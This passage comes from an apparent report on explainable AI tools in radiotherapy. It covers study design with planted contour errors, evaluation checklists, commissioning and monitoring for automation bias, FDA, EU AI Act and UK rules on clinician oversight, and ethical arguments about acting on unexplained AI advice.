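
Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two catch rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 readings.

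Only faulty sets count towards the 95. If 5% of sets are faulty, each condition needs about 1,900 readings, and the three conditions together need 5,700. At ten minutes per reading, that takes 950 hours.

The difference between 40% and 60% might be realistic when comparing a good tool with no tool. Adding explanations to advice has usually had a much smaller effect, so the study needs to be larger to measure it.

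| Catch rates compared | Faulty readings per condition | All readings, 5% faulty | All readings, 25% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 | 1,900 | 380 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 7,100 | 1,400 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 29,400 | 5,900 |

A study with 95 faulty readings per condition could therefore show that the tool works but would probably miss a five-point benefit from its explanations. Researchers who found no significant difference could not conclude that the explanations were useless, and should report the range of effects consistent with the data.

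The sample is even smaller for errors the tool missed. If the tool flags three quarters of the planted errors, only about 24 of the 95 faulty readings involve an unflagged error, which is too few to tell whether explanations made reviewers less careful about what the tool didn't flag.

The table also assumes that each reading comes from a different person. In practice, one reviewer checks many sets, and a careful reviewer tends to be careful with all of them. If each reviewer reads $m$ faulty sets and the correlation between readings by the same person is $\rho$, the number needed in separate groups grows by a factor of

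$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten faulty sets per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the number of readings needed per condition from 95 to about 180. Each condition then needs 18 reviewers, for a total of 54, and few departments have that many.

It is usually better for each reviewer to work in all three conditions, with different patients in each and the conditions in random order. Researchers can then compare each reviewer's results across conditions, which removes much of the effect of some reviewers being more careful than others. Each planted error should appear equally often in every condition, because some errors are harder to see than others. To see ten faulty sets per condition, a reviewer would have to read 600 sets in total if 5% were faulty, but only 120 if 25% were.

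### Reviewers who expect errors

Planting errors in 25% of sets saves a lot of time, but it probably makes reviewers more alert than they are in practice. Someone who has just found three errors in ten patients will look hard at the eleventh, whereas in the clinic the same person might go weeks without seeing a serious error.

The error rate affects how alert reviewers are, and it should also change how they interpret the same evidence. Suppose a slight kink in the cord contour appears in 60% of faulty sets and 10% of good ones. A kink then means a 67% chance of an error in an experiment where a quarter of sets are faulty, but only a 24% chance in a clinic where 5% are. A reviewer might reasonably redraw the contour in the experiment and leave it alone in the clinic.

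The catch rates from such an experiment are therefore likely to be higher than in daily practice, with and without the tool. The experiment could understate the tool's benefit, because alert reviewers may find most errors unaided, or overstate it, because they may read explanations that they would ignore on a normal day. Hiding the error rate from reviewers helps only until they have read enough sets to guess it.

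A department could instead plant errors in routine work at a realistic rate. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In radiotherapy, the planted cases would be copies of past patients' scans, and software would have to stop them from going past contour review. If ten reviewers each check 20 contour sets a week and one of the 20 is planted, together they review ten faulty sets a week. Each condition would take about ten weeks, and the only extra work would be the planted cases.

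This design has drawbacks too. Nobody has reference contours for the real patients, so a second reviewer would have to check a sample of cases to find good contours that the first reviewer made worse. Because the tool would influence real treatment, the study would also have to wait until after silent running and include independent checks. A reasonable compromise is to run the simulated study with many errors, then use fewer planted cases in supervised use to see whether the catch rate falls.

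### What three guidelines require

For explanations in general, the most specific guide is CLIX-M, a checklist for developers, researchers and reviewers of papers. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, set out 14 items under four headings. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.)

The first heading is the explanation's purpose. Under the second, clinicians rate its relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales, such as from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding these ratings together, because an explanation can be coherent without being useful. The third heading covers correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness and whether the explanation captures causes. Developers can test confidence by retraining the model several times and seeing how much the ranking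 of its inputs changes. The last heading includes bias, troubleshooting and the explanation's limitations.

The troubleshooting item is especially useful for contour review. Developers compare the main contributors to correct outputs with the main contributors to wrong ones and report how much the two sets overlap. If the explanations for false alarms are much the same as those for correct flags, a reviewer can't use them to tell which flags are correct.

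CLIX-M has two gaps, however. It defines correctness as agreement with a known right answer, such as the position of a tumour. A map can meet that standard without being faithful to the model, so developers also need a fidelity test. None of the 14 items requires researchers to measure whether clinicians make fewer errors with the explanation than without it. Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to refine it through a Delphi process, in which experts work towards agreement over several rounds.

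DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first small studies of AI decision support with real patients, applies to supervised use. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers must describe the intended patients and users, current practice and the system's planned place in the care pathway. For the contour checker, they would have to say whether it assists a dosimetrist's first review or an oncologist's final approval, because the same explanation could help at one step and only slow the other.

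DECIDE-AI covers what researchers report and does not set a minimum catch rate. Larger trials have separate guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the results, including how people used the AI and an analysis of its errors. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that radiotherapy researchers should record from the start how clinicians review and override recommendations, even before establishing the model's accuracy.

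The radiotherapy guideline, *A joint ESTRO and AAPM guideline for development, clinical validation and reporting* (2024), comes from ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). It contains 19 statements, each scored as "recommended" or "highly recommended". It covers eleven topics, chosen through a Delphi process, including contouring, planning, outcome prediction, the training and testing of models, quality assurance after updates, and whether others can obtain a model to verify it. Explainability is not a separate topic, so a department that wants to test an explanation has to combine this guideline with one such as CLIX-M and add a comparison of reviewers with and without the explanation.

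### How published studies measure up

Most published studies fall far short of this standard. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed cancer imaging studies and found that only about half validated their explanations. The rate was lower for the scans used most in radiotherapy, at 45% for CT and 43% for MRI, compared with 77% for mammography. Only 12% of the studies reported building the model into a decision support system. Only 17.5% shared their code, and outsiders can't repeat a fidelity test without the code or the model.

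Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, cite a review by Mohamed and colleagues of 69 studies of explainable AI in cancer. In that review, 83% of the studies did not involve clinicians and 87% did not rigorously assess the explanations. Barki and colleagues also cite an analysis of 62 studies of clinical decision support, which found that none evaluated fidelity, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings.

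The two cancer reviews seem to disagree about clinicians' role in validation. In the larger one, most of the studies that validated explanations relied on experts or users. The reviews may differ partly because Fotopoulos and colleagues counted even informal expert judgements as validation, including those that researchers had not labelled that way.

### Commissioning in one department

Commissioning means testing a system locally before staff use it on patients. A tool that worked in a published study may fail elsewhere because the scans, patients or contouring rules differ. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends testing on at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, including unusual ones, such as patients with metal implants, previous surgery or a very large or small body. The journal version of this guidance, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use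 of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026), covers the same steps, from selecting a system to monitoring it.

Testing 20 cases is enough to reveal that software outlines an organ badly in most patients, but often misses rare failures. If a serious error occurs in 3.5% of patients, there is a 49% chance that 20 randomly chosen cases contain none. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is 82%, and the department would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Choosing unusual patients makes failures more likely to appear, but the College still relies on people looking at every contour to catch the rest.

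After these tests, the department defines a scope of use, which lists the scans, treatments and patients the tests covered and any exclusions. The College's guidance is about contours, so a department would have to extend it to explanations. It could plant errors in its 20 cases and check that the tool flags them and correctly identifies the fault.

Local contouring rules make this testing necessary. When UK departments treat tumours in the spine with a few large, precise doses, they outline the spinal cord itself on MRI. For similar treatment elsewhere in the body, they outline the whole spinal canal out to the bone. A tool trained only on cord contours would flag correct canal contours as too wide. A reviewer who followed its explanation would make the contour wrong, even though the explanation was easy to understand and faithful to the tool's reasoning.

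Manufacturers often supply such tools already configured. ESTRO held a session on this problem at its 2026 congress, *Commissioning the precommissioned*, which covered the need for independent validation based on risk. Good documentation makes this validation easier. *AID-RT* offers a standard form, called a model card, on which developers of radiotherapy AI record a model's data, training and evaluation. A physicist can use the completed card to see which local patients differ from those in the training data, and test the model on these patients first.

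### Software updates and new scanners

An update can change the contours, the flags or the explanations, so the department should keep its commissioning cases and planted errors and run both versions on them. It should compare the results case by case, because a higher total can include new misses. If the old version flagged 30 of 40 planted errors and the new one flags 32, the new one may have flagged six new errors and missed four that the old one flagged. Reviewers who had learned to rely on the tool for errors like those four need to know before the update goes live that they will have to find them unaided. The department should also compare the reasons for each flag, since the new version may raise the same flag for a different reason.

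Comparing patients from before and after an update is less reliable, because the patients and reviewers may also have changed. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* covers three groups of 50 patients with rectal cancer, from before a department introduced contouring software, while it used the first version, and after an update. The researchers also ran the first version on the earliest group's scans, which staff had contoured entirely by hand. This was a useful precaution, because final contours that began as the software's drafts tend to resemble those drafts.

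The stored cases all come from the old scanner, so the department can't use them to test the tool on a new one. It needs new scans, and could run the tool silently on the first 20 patients while staff review contours without it. It should check the explanations even if the flags look right, because a change in the scan can alter an explanation without affecting accuracy, as it did with the synthetic mammograms. The department should do the same check when it changes a scan setting, contrast protocol or patient position.

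### Monitoring the tool and its users

Serious errors are too rare to show quickly that the software has become worse. If a department reviews 85 contour sets a month and 3.5% need major edits, it can expect about three that do. By chance alone, it will have a month with six or more about once a year, so a single bad month doesn't show that the software has declined. Most departments would do better to track how much reviewers edit every contour, which gives them far more data.

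*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* reports that editing decreased after about the first two months, and that reviewers then left about 40% of contours unedited. Users said they had standardised their practice and stopped making edits with no clinical effect. That would be an improvement, but editing could also have fallen because they stopped checking the contours carefully. The audit also detected changes in the manufacturer's models.

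In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues tried to detect such carelessness in a pilot study at a cancer centre in Cyprus. They compared the AI's contours with the final contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. For 13 of 14 structures, the four radiographers edited less than clinicians had when the system was commissioned. After the researchers presented the findings, the similarity between one radiographer's final contours and the AI's drafts fell from 0.95 to 0.66 over ten days, on a scale where 1 means no editing.

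Doolan and colleagues interpret this as reduced automation bias. It may be, but a radiographer who has just learned that colleagues are measuring their edits might also make unnecessary ones. The similarity score is consistent with both explanations because it doesn't measure whether the edits brought the contour closer to the true organ. A few planted errors each month, with reference contours for the same patients, would show whether the radiographer was catching more mistakes or only making more edits.

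## What the law requires for independent review and human oversight

The law mostly covers what a manufacturer must tell the people who use its software. It does not require departments to test their reviewers by planting errors. Legal systems differ on who must receive the manufacturer's information, and on whether it must explain a single output, such as one patient's dose, or only describe in general how the system works and how often it is right.

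In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians review the reasons for its advice. The European Union's AI Act adds transparency and oversight requirements for software that is already regulated as a medical device. The United Kingdom has no comparable AI statute and relies on its medical device, radiation and data protection laws.

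### The four US criteria for exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the exemption, which covers software only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
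2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A CT scan is a medical image, but the radiologist's written report on it is medical information. If a radiologist writes that a tumour is 4 cm across, exempt software can use that figure. Software that measures the tumour from the scan is a device, even if it gets the same result.

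The third criterion separates advice from instructions. A list of treatment options meets it, even if the software ranks them, but a specific treatment directive does not. The advice must also go to a professional, because software that advises patients is a device.

The statute is binding, but the guidance only gives the FDA's current interpretation of it. A manufacturer can take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

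### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth criterion is the closest US law comes to requiring an explanation. The FDA recommends that manufacturers give clinicians several kinds of information, on screen or in the labelling.

| Information | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | The system |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be | The system |
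| How the developers built the algorithm, on what data, and its results in clinical studies | The system |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | The single output |
| How the software applied its logic to this patient | The single output |

In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and reports any missing data. The FDA considers this enough to meet the fourth criterion.

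The other program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the written report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still treats it as a device because clinicians can't see which information it considers, whether its training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

A list of influential variables is a simple feature attribution. The FDA does not ask manufacturers to test whether such a list is faithful to the model, so an unfaithful list could appear to meet the criterion. This is less of a problem for the kidney program, because a doctor can compare its recommendation with the guideline, which is the kind of check Fok and Weld ask for.

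The criterion also concerns the manufacturer's intent, so software could meet it even if busy clinicians never open the explanation. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending that the most relevant information appear first to avoid overload, and by noting that some developers may need usability tests. These tests could include wrong recommendations to see whether clinicians reject them, but the FDA does not ask for this.

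### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. But *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, and *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental.

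The main relaxation is for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Such software normally fails the third criterion. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that this does not mean the software satisfies the third criterion, and that the FDA could change its policy. The National Law Review adds that the FDA has not said how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

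This relaxation would rarely apply to software that recommends a radiotherapy dose. If oncologists could reasonably choose either 50 or 54 Gy, neither is the only appropriate option, so the relaxation wouldn't cover a program that recommends just one of them.

The relaxed policy covers some risk predictions. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. By analogy, the policy might cover a program that used clinic records to estimate the risk of lung injury six months after radiotherapy, but it would not cover one that took texture measurements from the planning scan.

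Law firms gave conflicting accounts of what the FDA had done about automation bias and time-critical decisions. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA had removed its discussion of both, which allowed more uses of software to escape regulation. Greenberg Traurig reported that the FDA had moved the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth, and Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* gave a similar account of time-critical decisions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* said that software for such decisions was still a device. The National Law Review found one remaining reference to them under the third criterion and suggested it might be an oversight.

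The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January without that reference. In the current version, both subjects come under the fourth criterion. The FDA's definition of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The FDA considers the risk greater when a decision is urgent. It also says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

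JD Supra was therefore right about the third criterion, but the change exempts little software from regulation as a device, because a program has to meet all four criteria. Software that advises a radiographer while the patient lies on the treatment couch would probably still be a device, however clear its explanations were.

### Why auto-contouring remains a device

Auto-contouring software fails the first criterion because it analyses a scan. The FDA counts CT and MRI scans as medical images, and counts identifying normal or abnormal structures as analysis. Adding an explanation to each contour would not change this.

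Having a clinician review the output doesn't exempt the software either. The first device in the FDA's list of examples is software that uses CT or MRI scans to create a radiotherapy plan for a professional to review. It fails the first criterion because it analyses images, and the third because a treatment plan is a specific directive.

Manufacturers of contouring software usually obtain FDA clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They can show this by measuring contour accuracy, even if the software doesn't explain any of its contours. US law therefore sets a higher standard of explanation for software the FDA has not reviewed than for software it has. This makes some sense, because clinicians using exempt software can't rely on a regulator's review. But it means an oncologist may get less explanation from a cleared dose-prediction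 tool than from an exempt program that looks up guidelines.

The FDA's general advice on transparency for devices is not binding. In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guiding principles for machine-learning devices. They define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic, which is information about how the device reached an output. The words "when available" mean that a manufacturer can follow the principles without explaining individual outputs.

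### Which devices the AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Commercial products for contouring, dose prediction and planning will therefore usually be high-risk. A hospital that builds software only for its own patients can use an exemption that doesn't require a notified body, so that software would seem not to be high-risk.

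These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned, and on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage.

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A clinic could therefore buy contouring software in 2029 that does not have to meet them. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Manufacturers will have to decide whether retraining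 a network counts as a significant design change.

In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a larger change for medical devices, moving them to Section B of Annex I of the Act, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports. The Act's transparency and oversight duties do not apply directly to products in that section. The Omnibus moved only machinery there, so medical devices stay where they were.

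It did, however, let the Commission reduce the overlap between the two sets of rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit particular duties because product law already gives equal or better protection. The duties it may limit include those in Article 13 (transparency) and Article 14 (human oversight).

The Medical Device Regulation already requires clinical evidence, risk management and instructions that describe a device's performance and limitations. These requirements overlap with much of Article 13. But the regulation does not mention automation bias, so it would be harder to argue that it gives equal protection against that risk.

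Hospitals already have one duty under the Act, in force since February 2025, to address their staff's AI literacy. The Omnibus softened this duty, so a hospital must now take measures to support AI literacy but does not have to guarantee that any member of staff reaches a particular level.

### What manufacturers must provide under Articles 13 and 14

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A system's instructions must include its purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

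For contouring software, these circumstances might include a patient who is lying face down or has a metal implant. When appropriate, the instructions also describe how the system performs in particular groups of patients and what data were used to train and test it.

Two items in Article 13 relate more closely to the reasons for an output. The manufacturer must describe any technical ability of the system to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must give deployers information that helps them interpret that output. Both requirements apply only "where applicable".

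Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. The manufacturer must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
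- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A contouring product could meet several of these requirements with ordinary features that show the contour over the scan, let the reviewer redraw it, and block planning until someone has approved it. Awareness of automation bias is harder to design for. A warning in the manual would make users aware of the bias, but a clinician who knows about it can still follow wrong advice.

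Meeting the oversight duty also depends on working conditions that the manufacturer doesn't control. A radiographer with the authority to override a contour may not have time to do so. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the context of use, so a manufacturer of software for adaptive treatment should allow for this time pressure. For example, the software could show contours near the high-dose region first.

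### Whether the Act makes every clinical AI explain itself

People often claim that the AI Act requires clinical AI to explain its reasoning. The best support for this claim is in Article 13, which requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, and Article 14, which refers to interpretation tools. An oncologist who receives only the figure "54 Gy" probably cannot interpret it or judge when to override it, so a notified body could reasonably ask the manufacturer for more information.

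The duties cover only high-risk systems. They leave out devices that need no notified body and older models that have not changed. For medical devices, the duties don't begin until August 2028, so no court has yet ruled on how Article 13 applies to them.

The claim also confuses interpreting an output with knowing why the model produced it. A radiographer can interpret a bladder contour by looking at the scan. Someone using a toxicity prediction of 30% needs to know what the 30% refers to, how well such predictions have matched outcomes in similar patients, and when they are unreliable. That may be enough to use the prediction properly, even if nobody can say which inputs led to it.

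The words "where applicable" also suggest that the Act does not require every high-risk system to explain its outputs. If it did, the manufacturer would always have an explanation feature to describe. The Act instead requires enough information for proper use and oversight. How much is enough depends on the task, and a dose recommendation is more likely than a contour to need specific reasons.

Neither article sets a test of fidelity. If a manufacturer supplied a heatmap as an interpretation tool, the hospital would still need evidence that it accurately represents the model. Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, so a manufacturer that claims a heatmap shows the reasons for a contour should be able to support that claim.

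### Patients' rights to an explanation

Article 86 gives people affected by some AI-based decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers only systems listed in Annex III. The list includes emergency patient triage and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare services, but not contouring or dose recommendations in general. Radiotherapy patients therefore have no right under this article to an explanation of how software drew a contour.

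Where Article 86 applies, it requires an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which a hospital could give without describing the model's calculation. In a triage case, the hospital might explain that software suggested a category, that a nurse confirmed it, and that the patient's breathing rate and blood pressure were the main reasons.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may provide a separate right to information about automated decisions. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc reads Article 86 of the AI Act as applying only where the GDPR gives no such right.

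In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how different data would have changed the result, might be.

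An oncologist who reviews a contour and can change it is making the decision, so the GDPR right would not normally apply. But a human signature may not always rule it out. In 2023, the same court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. If oncologists approved a program's doses without examining them, a patient could use the same reasoning to claim an explanation. Both rulings concerned credit, so it is uncertain how a court would apply them to treatment.

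The rules may change. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Parliament and the Council are still negotiating them.

### The position in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the MHRA regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Software counts as a device if it has a medical purpose, and this includes most software that applies an algorithm to a patient's data to guide treatment. The regulations contain no general duty to explain an AI output. They place some decision-support software in the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. The MHRA has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes.

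The MHRA's AI strategy of April 2024 includes transparency and explainability among its principles. Both the strategy and the joint principles the MHRA published with the FDA and Health Canada are policy and do not create a separate legal duty. Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so British hospitals may receive the fuller instructions that manufacturers write to comply with the AI Act.

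The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. In September 2023, it recommended nine AI contouring products for external beam radiotherapy while researchers collect more evidence. The products need regulatory approval, and a healthcare professional has to review the contours. NICE did not require the software to explain the contours, which is reasonable for organs with visible edges.

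British radiation law requires human involvement regardless of how the software works. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, a practitioner must justify each exposure. For radiotherapy, the practitioner must also ensure that exposure of the target is planned for the individual patient and that its delivery is appropriately verified. These duties apply even if the software does not explain its output, but poor information makes them harder to carry out. EU countries have comparable rules under a 2013 directive on radiation protection.

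UK data protection law now differs slightly from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revises the rules on automated decisions, which it defines as those made with no "meaningful human involvement". An oncologist who could change a dose but approves every recommendation without reading it might not count as meaningfully involved. The safeguards for significant automated decisions include information about the decision and a way to contest it.

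### Two tools under the three systems

One hypothetical program, a contouring tool, outlines organs on a planning CT. Another, a dose adviser, uses a language model to read a lung cancer patient's clinic letters, lung function results and radiology report, and then recommends a treatment schedule. The dose adviser does not take scans as input.

| | Contouring program | Dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
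| United States | A device, because it analyses a scan | May be exempt if it lists options and the oncologist can review their basis |
| European Union | A device and normally high-risk; Articles 13 and 14 apply from August 2028 to new or significantly changed models | Normally the same |
| Great Britain | A device; NICE requires professional review for the products it recommends | Probably a device, possibly in the lowest risk class |

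For the contouring program, the simpler case, none of the three legal systems clearly requires an explanation of why it drew a particular line. The EU will require the most information about the program's accuracy and limitations, and the most attention to human oversight. The manufacturer can offer an explanation in all three, but the program still needs regulatory approval and someone to check the contours.

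Whether US law exempts the adviser depends on its design. It could list 60 Gy in 30 fractions and 55 Gy in 20, name the guideline behind each, link to the full trial reports and show how the patient resembles the people in those trials. That design uses written information, gives options to a professional and lets the oncologist check the evidence, so it has a good case for exemption if the decision isn't urgent.

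If the software instead recommended only 54 Gy, based on patterns the model learned from past patients, and added a fluent paragraph of reasons, the FDA would probably treat it as a device. A single dose is a specific treatment output, and the FDA's relaxed policy would not cover it if other doses were also appropriate. The paragraph might not describe how the model reached the dose, and the oncologist would have no accepted source to check it against.

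In the EU, the first version would gain much less from its links to guidelines and trials, because the Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for advice whose basis a clinician can review. Software that only retrieves a document may fall outside the regulation, but the adviser matches evidence to a patient and recommends treatment, so a notified body would have to assess it. Because a wrong dose can kill or permanently injure a patient, the adviser could also fall into a higher risk class than the contouring program. The links would still help the manufacturer show that oncologists can interpret the advice and override it.

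In Great Britain, the same adviser might reach hospitals on the manufacturer's own declaration that it complies. NICE's recommendation covers only contouring, so a department would have to check for itself whether the adviser reads clinic letters correctly, cites real trials and matches them to the right patients. The oncologist would still have to justify the treatment and would need enough time to open the trial reports.

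## Responsibility, consent and clinical skill

An oncologist can meet every legal requirement and still treat a patient based on advice that nobody can explain. Some ethicists think this is wrong even if the advice is usually right. Their objection matters most for outputs such as a recommended dose, which the oncologist can't check against the scan.

### The argument that clinicians need reasons

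The steps of the argument are:

1. Clinicians must answer for the treatment they give.
2. Answering for a treatment means giving reasons why it was right for the patient.
3. A black-box model gives advice without reasons.
4. A clinician who treats a patient on that advice alone therefore can't answer for the treatment, and shouldn't give it.

Supporters add that clinicians are liable for advice they can't interpret, yet can't justify rejecting it because it comes with no reasoning to refute. Opponents reply that the advice is only one part of a clinician's assessment, according to *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. That reply works for a bladder contour, because the oncologist can say the line follows the bladder wall. It works less well for a dose of 54 Gy if the model's advice is the only reason to choose that dose over 50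 Gy.

The philosopher Alex John London objected in 2019 that medicine has never required this kind of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still can't explain lithium's effect on mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), which argues against relying on black-box advice, calls this the best objection to its position. London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed the theory was wrong. On London's view, good results in careful tests are reason enough to follow advice, so the second premise holds only if "reasons" includes such results.

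One reply is that a psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why a particular patient should take it. A dose model chooses a dose for each patient, and nobody can explain that choice. If a patient had radiotherapy to the same lung ten years ago, the oncologist needs to know whether the model took that into account.

A trial that randomly assigned patients to the model's dose or the usual one could answer part of this reply, because it would test the model's choices as a whole. The result would not cover the patient with earlier radiotherapy if the trial had excluded such people. But the oncologist could learn of this gap from the trial's exclusions and the model's list of inputs, without an explanation of the individual dose.

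*“Just” accuracy?* (2022) takes London's point about uncertainty in medicine seriously, but argues that procedural fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Suppose two patients need the only available place for proton therapy. The one who doesn't get it can reasonably ask why, and being told that the model is accurate wouldn't give them a reason they could dispute. The explanation would also have to be faithful, or the patient would be disputing a reason that played no part in the decision.

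In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) distinguish ordinary medical uncertainty from opacity that developers build into a system. A hospital can avoid such opacity by buying a different product. They conclude that the need for explanation grows with the risk to the patient, not that opaque systems are always wrong.

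London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate advice can kill. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, which gives designers a reason to build them even if black boxes are more accurate. This preference would matter if it stopped clinicians from using black boxes, but radiotherapy staff already use opaque contouring software widely and mostly like it.

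London's objection defeats the case for a general ban on unexplained advice, but it gives little support to current dose models because very few radiotherapy outcome models have reached prospective trials. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) suggests that clinicians can justify decisions by combining an explanation with facts about the system's design, training data and reliability. For an untested dose model, clinicians lack the facts about reliability, and an explanation can't replace them.

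### Who answers for a faulty contour

Suppose contouring software marks a real patient's spinal cord in the wrong place, as in the planted-error example. A dosimetrist reviews the contour and an oncologist approves it. The cord then receives too high a dose, which several people could have prevented.

| | What they control | When they would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Dosimetrist and oncologist | Whether to accept the contour | A competent colleague with the same time and information would have corrected it |
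| Department | Local testing, training and time for review | It skipped the tests or left too little time |
| Manufacturer | Training data, warnings and updates | It sold a defective product or failed to warn of a known fault |

The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make with AI, as Ibrahim and Hudson report. Under English law, a missed error is negligent only if the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard, in which case an NHS employer normally pays the compensation.

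*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025) warns that opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error and who was negligent. For the cord contour, the department can easily establish part of this by comparing the software's draft with the approved version and recalculating the dose. It is harder to show that the manufacturer should have prevented the fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient may only have to show that one is likely.

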